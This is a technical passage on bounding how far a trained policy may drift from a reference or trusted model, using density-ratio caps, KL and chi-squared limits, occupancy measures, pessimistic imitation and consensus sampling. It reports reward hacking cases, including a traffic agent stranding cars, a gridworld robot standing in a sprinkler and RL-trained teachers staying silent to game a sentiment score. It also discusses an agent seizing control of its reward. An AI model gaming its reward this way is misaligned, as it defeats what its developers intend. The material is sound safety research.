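A limit on a policy's outputs also limits anything those outputs determine. If complete outputs obey a density-ratio cap, so do their opening words, the scores a grader gives them and the effects of running them as programs, provided that the grader and the computer treat the same output alike under both policies. Developers often measure a divergence on single tokens or actions, but they worry about long outputs, thousands of outputs, or the condition in which an agent leaves a patient. A limit on single tokens or actions constrains these much more weakly.

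### How limits on tokens accumulate

A language model writes one token at a time, so an output's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Even if no token's ratio exceeds 1.01, the ratio of a 1,000-token output can reach 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. The yardstick event, with a reference probability of one in a million, could then make up 2.1% of outputs.

The same token cap also limits the other measures, which accumulate in different ways:

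| Measure | Largest value for one token | How it accumulates | Limit for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0099 | adds | none (the sum exceeds 1) |
| Reverse KL | 0.00995 | adds | 9.95 nats |
| Rényi, any order above 1 | 0.00995 | adds | 9.95 |
| Chi-squared | 0.01 | 1 + χ² multiplies | about 21,000 |
| Density ratio | 1.01 | multiplies | about 21,000 |

For reverse KL, the sum is exact if the token terms are averaged over text generated by the trained policy. The other rows give upper limits. Small per-token changes can quickly add up to a large total variation. Suppose a policy copies the reference except that it inserts a forbidden word with probability 0.001 at each position. The total variation is 0.001 per token, but 63% of the policy's 1,000-token outputs contain the word.

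To guarantee a probability ratio of at most 10 for 1,000-token outputs through a uniform token-level cap, a developer would have to cap each token's ratio at 1.0023. A token with a probability of 0.5 could then rise only to 0.501. Capping the ratio of the complete output at 10 is less restrictive, because the policy can make one decisive token ten times as likely and leave the others unchanged.

Token-level KL penalties have a related weakness. Zhang and Ba compare them with sequence-level KL penalties, which penalize each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. A token-level penalty covers only the divergence at each token's own position, so it does not discourage a token that leads into a passage where the policy departs from the reference. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level form for reasoning tasks, where outputs are long and rewards are reliable. That recommendation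 is less convincing when the reward is a flawed proxy.

The penalty's effect also depends on how the KL is estimated. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) estimates the KL at each token as log w + 1/w − 1, where w is the token's density ratio. The mean of this estimate is the reverse KL, but Zhang and Ba point out that its gradient is the gradient of forward KL. That gradient weights each sampled token by 1 − 1/w, which never exceeds 1. At a ratio of 3,000, the penalty lowers the token's effective reward by just under β, compared with the earlier results of 8β for the reverse KL penalty and 3,000β for the chi-squared penalty. If an exploit's reward advantage is larger than β, this penalty cannot outweigh it at any ratio.

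### Repeated outputs and repeated actions

Deployed models produce many outputs, so the next table gives the highest probability that the yardstick event occurs at least once in 1,000 independent outputs.

| Limit on each output | In one output | At least once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the reference | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Density-ratio cap, 10 | 0.001% | 1% |
| Rényi, order 4, 2.303 | 0.018% | 16% |
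| Chi-squared, 9 | 0.30% | 95% |
| Reverse KL, 2.303 nats | 20% | almost 100% |

The 1% figure for the cap does not require the outputs to be independent. If the cap holds for each output whatever came before it, the probability is at most 1,000 × 0.00001, or 1%.

Harms that require several outputs can grow faster. Suppose a fraud succeeds only if a model gives a particular wrong answer in three messages in a row, and the reference model gives that answer once in a hundred messages. With the reference model, the fraud succeeds once in a million attempts. Under a cap of 10 on each message, the wrong answer can rise to one message in ten and the fraud can succeed once in a thousand attempts, because the caps multiply to 1,000 over three messages.

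Agents face this problem at every action. An agent that uses best-of-4 sampling for each of 20 actions has a combined cap of 4^20, or about a trillion. Applying best-of-4 to whole runs would keep the cap at 4, but the agent would have to complete four runs before choosing one. It could do that in a simulator, but not where actions have irreversible effects.

### What clipping does in PPO and GRPO

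The clipping described earlier restricts token ratios relative to a recent policy, not the reference. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) generates a batch of outputs with the current policy and then makes several updates on that batch. Let u be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than average. PPO maximizes the mean of

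min(u A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip keeps its first argument between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and a typical ε is 0.2. GRPO uses the same rule but computes A by comparing an output's reward with the mean reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt.

This rule removes gradients but does not bound u. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once u exceeds 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage stops once u falls below 1 − ε. But u can still leave this range, because one large update can carry it past the limit before the clip acts, and updates for other tokens change the same network weights. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that a ratio already outside the range can move further out, and notes that ratios above 4 occur in practice. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) cites a proof that the KL divergence between the policies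 before and after such updates has no bound. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the rule also acts only on sampled tokens, so the probabilities of other tokens can drift.

Even under a strict limit on u, the allowed changes would compound from batch to batch, as they do under a cap when developers keep resetting the reference. If the limit were a factor of 1.2 per batch, a token's probability could grow tenfold in 13 batches and rise from one in a million to 0.87 in 75 batches.

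### The case against token ratios

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that token ratios are a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. The total variation between two next-token distributions is half the mean of |u − 1| under the older policy. PPO checks |u − 1| only for the sampled token, and that single value is a very noisy estimate of the mean when the vocabulary has a long tail of rare tokens.

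PPO's ratio clipping can restrict small shifts in probability and allow large ones. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 0.01 of probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range, although 0.19 of probability has moved. Small differences between the sampling and training software also make ratios especially unstable for rare tokens.

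An alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), blocks an update only if it would move the token's ratio further from 1 and the divergence between the two next-token distributions already exceeds a threshold. The divergence can be total variation or KL. Computing it over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO approximates it using the changes in probability of either the sampled token or the 20 most likely tokens. The two approximations performed about equally well.

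In one experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so stable training should approach a perfect score. Methods without any limit collapsed, while DPPO came close to the maximum reward. A much simpler rule also prevented the collapse by blocking updates only when the output had a negative advantage and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This rule blocked at most 0.5% of updates. In five larger training set-ups, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores.

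These results concern the stability and speed of training. Rare outputs give a reason to limit the density ratio instead of total variation. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred hardly changes total variation, but a guarantee about rare events has to prevent it. Qi and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned much faster without clipping on tokens whose probability was below 0.1. Faster learning from unlikely tokens helps a model pick up useful reasoning steps, but it can also help the model pick up exploits. In their RLHF tests, DPPO scored higher on the learned reward model, but that model is the proxy, so we can't tell from the score whether DPPO reduced overoptimization.

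*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes DPPO for using the same threshold at every position. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) questions whether the sampled token's ratio shows if an update will increase the divergence, and derives a test from the divergence itself.

Improvement is also harder to guarantee for long outputs. Qi and colleagues prove that a policy's improvement is at least an estimate computed from the older policy's samples, minus an error term. For rewards between −1 and 1, that term is 2T(T − 1)D², where T is the number of tokens and D is the largest total variation between the two policies at any position. At 1,000 tokens, D has to be below 0.0007 to keep the error term below 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds that grow more slowly with length, and discards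 whole outputs that violate its limit. But this limit too compares the policy only with the one that generated the batch.

### Visited states

An agent's actions change the situations it faces later. The occupancy measure describes the result. It gives each pair of a state s and an action a the share of discounted time that the policy spends on it:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

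where the sum runs over time steps t, and the discount γ gives later steps less weight. The policy's normalized return is the mean reward under μ_π. The earlier inequalities therefore apply to agents if w is the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures.

Small changes in actions can produce large changes in occupancy. Suppose a delivery robot following the reference policy has a 0.01% chance of leaving the road at each step and can never return. At γ = 0.99, it spends about 1% of its discounted time off the road. A trained policy that raises the chance to 1% per step spends 50% of its discounted time there. The KL divergence between the action distributions, averaged over the trained policy's discounted time, is 0.018 nats. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures is 1.6 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is 24.5.

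Occupancy can understate how often a brief disaster happens. At γ = 0.99, a crash that lasts one step takes up at most 1% of a run's discounted time. If crashes at the start of a run take up one millionth of discounted time under the reference, they happen in one run in 10,000. A chi-squared limit of 9 on occupancy lets that share rise to 0.003, which means a crash in 30% of runs.

### Correlated proxies

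*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses occupancy measures to define reward hacking and to derive a way of preventing it. The paper calls a proxy reward r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount where the reference policy rarely or never goes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy.

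The definition covers learned reward models. If a model's mean squared error under the reference is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

Let G be the gain in mean proxy reward over the reference and G* the gain in mean true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

G* ≥ (G − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r,

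where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. The policy must never visit a state-action pair that the reference never visits. The proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the standardized proxy minus r times the standardized true reward, a difference with variance 1 − r².

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, for example, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the proxy gain is below 0.6, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The proxy gain G equals √χ² times the correlation between the density ratio and the proxy under the reference. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if that correlation exceeds √(1 − r²), which is 0.6 at r = 0.8 and 0.87 at r = 0.5.

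Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where a policy could improve both the proxy and true rewards, but the lower bound never rises above zero. In these environments, much of the proxy's variation comes from the starting state, which the agent cannot choose. Maximizing the bound still prevents reward hacking, but it may not improve on the reference policy.

A developer also has to know r, and rare events can make it much lower than it appears. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree exactly on ordinary behaviour, where both have a standard deviation of 1. On a one-in-a-million event, the true reward is −10,000 while the proxy has its average value. The correlation is then about 0.1, but a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing the event, in which case the measured correlation is 1.

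Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Their bound is

G* ≥ r G − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²).

In the example with a proxy gain of 0.9, this bound guarantees a true gain of 0.46 instead of 0.375. Both bounds become positive at the same proxy gain, so they prove improvement over the reference in the same cases. Liu and colleagues also explain that the policy has to avoid states the reference never visits, because the correlation doesn't restrict rewards there and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Their method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in several environments, though worst-case return is also what it optimizes.

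### Why limits on actions are not enough

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action distributions cannot give a similar guarantee. Their result covers every f-divergence and every increasing function of its average over time. For each such penalty, they construct an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy raises the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

The construction uses a good state that leads to a bad one. The reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the other policy leaves with twice that probability. No action's density ratio exceeds 2. At γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5, the KL divergence between the action distributions in the good state is 0.0039 nats, and the true reward falls by 0.083 standard deviations. At γ = 0.999, the KL divergence is about ten times smaller but the loss is the same, so any fixed penalty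 is too weak over a long enough horizon.

In the proof, the horizon is chosen after the penalty, but a developer may know the horizon in advance. The KL divergence between occupancy measures is at most the discounted sum of the action KL terms, so the developer could strengthen the penalty in proportion to the known horizon. This would limit the change in visited states, although KL would still constrain rare events only weakly.

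If a language model gives one answer to each prompt and the complete answer counts as a single action, every f-divergence has the same value for actions and for occupancy. If each token counts as an action instead, this still holds for KL, without the factor 1 − γ, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two values to differ when developers train models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

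### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The occupancy ratio in χ² has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), trains a discriminator network to distinguish the current policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. ORPO subtracts a term proportional to the estimated ratio from each reward, updates the policy with PPO, and repeats.

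In the glucose task, the discriminator's estimates were close to the correct values, but very large ratios made training unstable. ORPO therefore clips the term it subtracts and drops the top and bottom 1% of values when it estimates χ². Without the clipping, training failed with numerical errors. These measures weaken the protection against rare states. At a χ² of 9, the yardstick event makes up 0.3% of samples, so dropping the top 1% would remove it and the estimated divergence would be close to zero.

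### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. A policy trained without regularization stopped a car on a motorway on-ramp, which kept the main road fast and left the cars behind it stranded.
- In glucose monitoring, the policy gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of their health.
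- In pandemic mitigation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits some political costs.
- In RLHF, a 70-million-parameter reward model is the proxy, and one with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds at the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose results are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

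| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
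| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, chi-squared on states and actions scored −47.6, well above the reference and far above the unregularized policy. KL on states and actions reached −48.9, so most of this improvement came from measuring occupancy instead of actions. Both divergences beat the reference over about a fivefold range of penalty strengths.

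Chi-squared had its clearest advantage in the gridworld. In the full results, a KL run on states and actions scored 7.32, better than the 6.86 in the table but well below chi-squared's 9.17. In the pandemic task, KL did better when the penalty used states alone, and chi-squared did better with states and actions. Every regularized policy in that task scored far below the one trained on the true reward. In traffic control, chi-squared on states barely improved on the reference. KL on states had a much better median, but its standard deviation across seeds was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

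For RLHF, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Chi-squared was easier to tune, beating the reference at all five strengths tested between 0.0008 and 0.08, whereas KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. In a separate evaluation judged by GPT-4o-mini, the five chi-squared models each won 52% to 54% of comparisons with the reference, while one of the KL models won only 12%. Choosing the best strength required the true reward, which a developer would not normally have, so a wide range of workable strengths may matter more in practice than a slightly higher best score.

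However, the RLHF experiment may not be a fair test of reverse KL. Its KL term was log w + 1/w − 1, the same expression as in GRPO, and the researchers added it directly to the training loss. By Zhang and Ba's analysis, this would give the gradient of forward KL. Under the same analysis, the chi-squared term, w + 1/w − 2, has the gradient of forward KL plus half of chi-squared. The KL model's failure may therefore reflect the weakness of forward KL against rare outputs.

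## When the reference is a learned imitation of a trusted policy

The limits so far compare the trained policy with the reference policy, π_ref. Developers usually care about the trusted policy, π_tr, which is the behaviour of the people or systems whose outputs the reference learned to imitate. The reference is a model fitted to samples from π_tr, and it may assign a rare event a much higher probability than π_tr does.

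### What imitation training controls

Imitation training raises the model's average log-probability on the trusted policy's outputs, which makes KL(π_tr || π_ref) small with enough data. This is a forward KL, so by the earlier bound, a model within b nats can still give a total probability of 1 − exp(−b) to outputs that the trusted policy never produces. An error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which allows a 63% probability of such outputs.

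Imitation does limit how badly the model underestimates the probability of what the trusted policy does. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the chance that a sample from the data source, here the trusted policy, is at least N times as likely under the source as under the model. This chance is at most KL(π_tr || π_ref) / (log N − 1), which is 17% at 1 nat and N = 1,000. The bound matters for best-of-n sampling, which can only find good answers that the model produces often enough. But a guarantee about rare failures needs a bound on the opposite ratio, π_ref / π_tr. The paper also points out that the KL divergence from the source generally can't be estimated, because the source's probabilities are unknown. An exception is a model trained to imitate another model whose probabilities are available.

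Factual errors can make the opposite ratio infinite. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a base model fitted to error-free text will still produce errors if it is well calibrated and the facts follow no learnable pattern. They use the example of birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A source that never states a wrong birthday gives these errors zero probability, so the model's density ratio to the source is infinite. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate the source poorly.

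### Which limits chain

Cohen and colleagues use an example with two outcomes to show that KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted policy π_tr never takes a forbidden action, while the reference π_ref and the trained policy π both take it 1% of the time. Then KL(π_tr || π_ref) is about 0.01 nats and KL(π || π_ref) is zero because the two policies are identical, but KL(π || π_tr) is infinite.

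Even if the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref || π_tr), were small, adding it to the policy's KL divergence from the reference would not bound the policy's KL divergence from the trusted policy. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under the trusted policy. A reference with KL(π_ref || π_tr) = 0.1 nats can produce it 1.2% of the time, and a policy within 0.1 nats of that reference can produce it 8.7% of the time. The policy's KL divergence from the trusted policy is then 0.90 nats, while the two smaller divergences sum to only 0.2.

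Density-ratio caps do chain. If π(y) ≤ k π_ref(y) and π_ref(y) ≤ m π_tr(y) for every output, then

π(y) ≤ k m π_tr(y).

Total variation also chains, by addition, but limiting it does little to constrain rare events. The next table considers an event with a trusted probability of one in a million. The second and third columns assume the same yardstick limit between the trusted policy and the reference as between the reference and the trained policy. The last column assumes that imitation has only brought KL(π_tr || π_ref) down to 0.01 nats, so the reference can produce the event about 1% of the time.

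| Limit | Largest probability under the reference | Largest under the trained policy | Largest under the trained policy, imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Reverse KL, 2.303 nats | 0.20 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Chi-squared, 9 | 0.0030 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Rényi, order 4, 2.303 | 0.00018 | 0.0087 | 0.18 |
| Density-ratio cap, 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

Capping the density ratio between the reference and the trusted policy, and between the trained policy and the reference, keeps the event's probability below one in 10,000. If the reference is learned by imitation instead, the same cap on the trained policy allows a probability of 10%. The cap still does better than the other limits, but it allows the trained policy to multiply any error already in the reference.

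### A Bayesian imitator in a new situation

Cohen and colleagues test whether a larger dataset or a better learner would solve this problem by considering an ideal learner, Solomonoff induction. It predicts by averaging over all computable predictors, each with a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the size of its program in bits. It updates these weights as data arrive. In their setting, trusted humans choose the first actions in one long sequence of actions and observations, and the learner imitates them from there. An agent then maximizes a proxy utility while staying within a KL limit of the imitator.

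Their Theorem 1 concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. Let E be such an event, and let v be any target below the highest achievable expected utility. Some policy then exceeds v and has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × history) + d.

K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something. The first two terms are the lengths for the utility function and the event. The third is for the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that searches for a good policy. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2, but its proof gives the tighter bound used here.)

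The proof modifies each program that predicts the humans' actions so that it behaves as before until E happens and then follows the near-optimal policy. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data observed before then cannot change the ratio of their weights. Since this holds for every program, the modified programs together have a weight of at least 2^(−Δ) when E occurs.

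This argument holds even if the trusted humans would never follow the near-optimal policy after E, because the imitator has not yet seen what they do in that situation.

More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, reaching a particular time step is always unprecedented, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so even a very distant time step can be a simple new event. An agent can copy the imitator, keeping the KL divergence at zero, until a suitable event occurs, and then use its whole KL budget.

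The theorem shows that such a policy exists. The policy is dangerous only if achieving near-maximal proxy utility is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues argue is plausible for an agent that could seize control of its own reward. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed exactly, so the result applies to real models only by analogy.

### What a stricter divergence changes

Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for KL, but the proof in their appendix also implies a result for the stricter limits. If π* is the near-optimal policy, the weight of the altered programs gives, for every sequence of actions y after E,

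π_ref(y) ≥ 2^(−Δ) π*(y).

The density ratio of π* is therefore at most 2^Δ everywhere, so its max-divergence and its Rényi divergence at every order are at most Δ bits. The policy satisfies a density-ratio cap of 2^Δ, just as it does a KL limit of Δ bits.

The limits differ at smaller budgets. Suppose that Δ is 20 bits, that the imitator gives the altered programs a weight of exactly 2^(−20), about one in a million, and that nothing else in the imitator behaves like π*. A policy can then follow π* in some runs and the rest of the imitator in the others. The two-outcome formula gives the largest share of runs in which it can follow π*:

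| Limit | 10 bits | 15 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 55% | 79% | 100% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 3.1% | 18% | 100% |
| Rényi, order 4 | 0.55% | 7.4% | 100% |
| Max-divergence | 0.10% | 3.1% | 100% |

The max-divergence limit of 10 bits is a density-ratio cap of 2^10, or 1,024. A program that searches over plans would probably be much longer than the 20 bits used here to simplify the arithmetic. If Δ were 1,000 bits, a 10-bit KL limit would still allow π* in about 1% of runs, whereas the cap would allow it in a fraction 2^(−990) of runs.

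These figures for the cap are not guarantees, because the proof gives only a lower bound on the imitator's weight for π*. Other programs may behave the same way, and other near-optimal policies may be just as harmful. To guarantee that a cap of 1,024 keeps such behaviour below 0.1%, a developer would need an upper bound on that behaviour's total probability under the imitator, which the theorem does not provide.

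### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this kind of behaviour in a language model. They used the open model Mixtral-8x7B, without fine-tuning, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher's part with reinforcement learning, while the original model wrote the student's replies. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

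A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a KL budget for the whole episode into the policy network. At each token, the network determined how much of the remaining budget to use and mixed its own distribution with the original model's accordingly. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, then discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

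The teachers with 20 nats learned to output nothing. The student's replies then became empty too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. These teachers also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into an episode. The teachers with 10 nats moved towards the same pattern but could not reliably keep the student's replies empty.

Most of the KL came from the first few exchanges. Once the transcript contained several empty replies, the original model tended to continue the pattern, so further empty replies added little KL. When the researchers doubled the episode length and kept the total KL budget the same, the share of empty replies rose at 20 nats and stayed about the same at 10 nats, even though the KL per token halved. They conclude that developers should consider an output's total KL rather than its KL per token.

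GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the 10-nat teachers better than the original model in 15.3% of comparisons, the 20-nat teachers better than the original model in 11.3%, and the 20-nat teachers better than the 10-nat teachers in 17.7%. The margins of error were about four percentage points. The judge found the 20-nat transcripts more complex or unpredictable than the original model's in only 4% of cases.

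The experiment supports part of the theory. The model was able to switch to a simple pattern within its KL budget and then continue it with little additional KL divergence. But the theorem attributes the simplicity of behaviour to its being optimal, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not why the teachers' behaviour was simple.

It is also unclear how much of the failure came from imperfect imitation. The researchers think it implausible that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the 10-nat teachers were further from the source of the training data than from the model. But nobody measured this, and web pages with missing text might make such transcripts more common. The reward was also a poor proxy for good teaching, so if silence was common enough in the source, even a perfect imitation of it could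 have failed under the same budget.

A density-ratio cap of the same size would probably not have prevented the silence. The implementation subtracted each sampled token's log-ratio from the budget, so once a transcript had used up its budget, the policy had to return to the original model's probabilities. This already works somewhat like a cap of e^10 or e^20 on the whole transcript. A cap improves on KL for events that a policy makes common in only some of its outputs, but these teachers used their budgets in nearly every episode.

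### A pessimistic imitator

Limiting a policy's density ratio to the reference does not limit its ratio to the trusted policy, because imitation alone does not limit π_ref / π_tr. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does limit π_ref / π_tr. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, rather than averaging over the models. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

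Suppose two models are plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.345 | 0.30 |
| Forbidden | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.10 |

If model 1 is correct, averaging gives the forbidden action a probability that an optimizer can amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives it none.

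The imitator ranks models by posterior weight and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The cutoff α is unrelated to the Rényi order. If the demonstrator's true policy has prior weight w₀, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w₀. While it is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator, so the first cap in the chain is m = 1.

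Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference for KL regularization. Since π_ref is never above π_tr, KL(π || π_ref) is at least KL(π || π_tr). Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the trusted policy, and actions the trusted policy never takes remain impossible. They describe this as replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

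The same reasoning applies to density-ratio caps and Rényi limits, which are stricter than KL limits. Lowering π_ref raises every density ratio, so a cap or Rényi limit that holds relative to the imitator also holds relative to the trusted policy. The choice of divergence still matters because the pessimistic imitator removes only imitation error. A KL limit still lets the policy amplify events that are rare but possible under the trusted policy.

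### The price of asking for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. If θ is its probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite. But the bound on this sum is very loose. With ten possible actions, w₀ = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, which keeps the true policy in the plausible set with 99% probability, the bound is about 2.4 × 10^20. The imitator could ask half the time for about 2 × 10^21 steps before reaching it.

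In a small simulation, the imitator asked for help far less often. The demonstrator was a travel agent who chose four restaurant features for each of three clients, and a client quit on noticing that the choices no longer followed the right probabilities. The imitator considered about half a million possible demonstrators. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. But the simulated demonstrator was one of the candidates the imitator considered, as the theory requires.

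Asking also weakens the guarantee over long periods. Counting the demonstrator's answers, the total probability of an action is its probability under the imitator plus θ times its probability under the demonstrator. This is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability, and the factors multiply from step to step. As a bad event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, the paper's bound on its probability over a whole lifetime therefore falls only with the cube of the logarithm of that rarity, although events that the demonstrator would never cause stay impossible.

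No one can yet run this method at the scale of a language model. Computing a posterior over all plausible demonstrators is intractable, and a real person's policy is unlikely to match any model in the set exactly. Choosing α requires an estimate of w₀. If the plausible models disagree enough, the imitator may give every action almost no probability, and a policy regularized to it must keep asking for help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards an approximation, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

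### Consensus sampling

A more practical method replaces the posterior with a handful of existing models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of the available models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then computes that output's probability under every model and accepts the output with probability

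(mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all the probabilities).

After R rejections, it returns nothing. An output that only one model finds likely will usually be rejected, even if it looks harmless.

For any set of unsafe outputs, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This is a density-ratio cap relative to the average of the safe models, so it can be multiplied by the caps from later steps. If a developer drew n outputs from the algorithm and returned the one with the highest proxy reward, the combined cap would be nR. The guarantee requires enough safe models, whereas the pessimistic imitator requires the true demonstrator to be among its candidates.

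The guarantee again weakens as the safe models disagree more. Suppose there are three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2 (the sum over outputs of the smaller of their two probabilities). The algorithm then returns nothing with probability at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing an answer at least 99% of the time requires R = 44, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models.

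Kalai, Kalai and Zamir tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling returned none. The share of prompts without an answer fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because both safe sources were the same image model and so overlapped completely.

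Separately trained language models may overlap very little, and for long texts the overlap can be exponentially small. The algorithm would then almost always return nothing. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) instead returns one of the rejected outputs after R failures, but its risk bound depends on how often this happens. When the models barely overlap, it happens almost every time, so the bound gives little protection.
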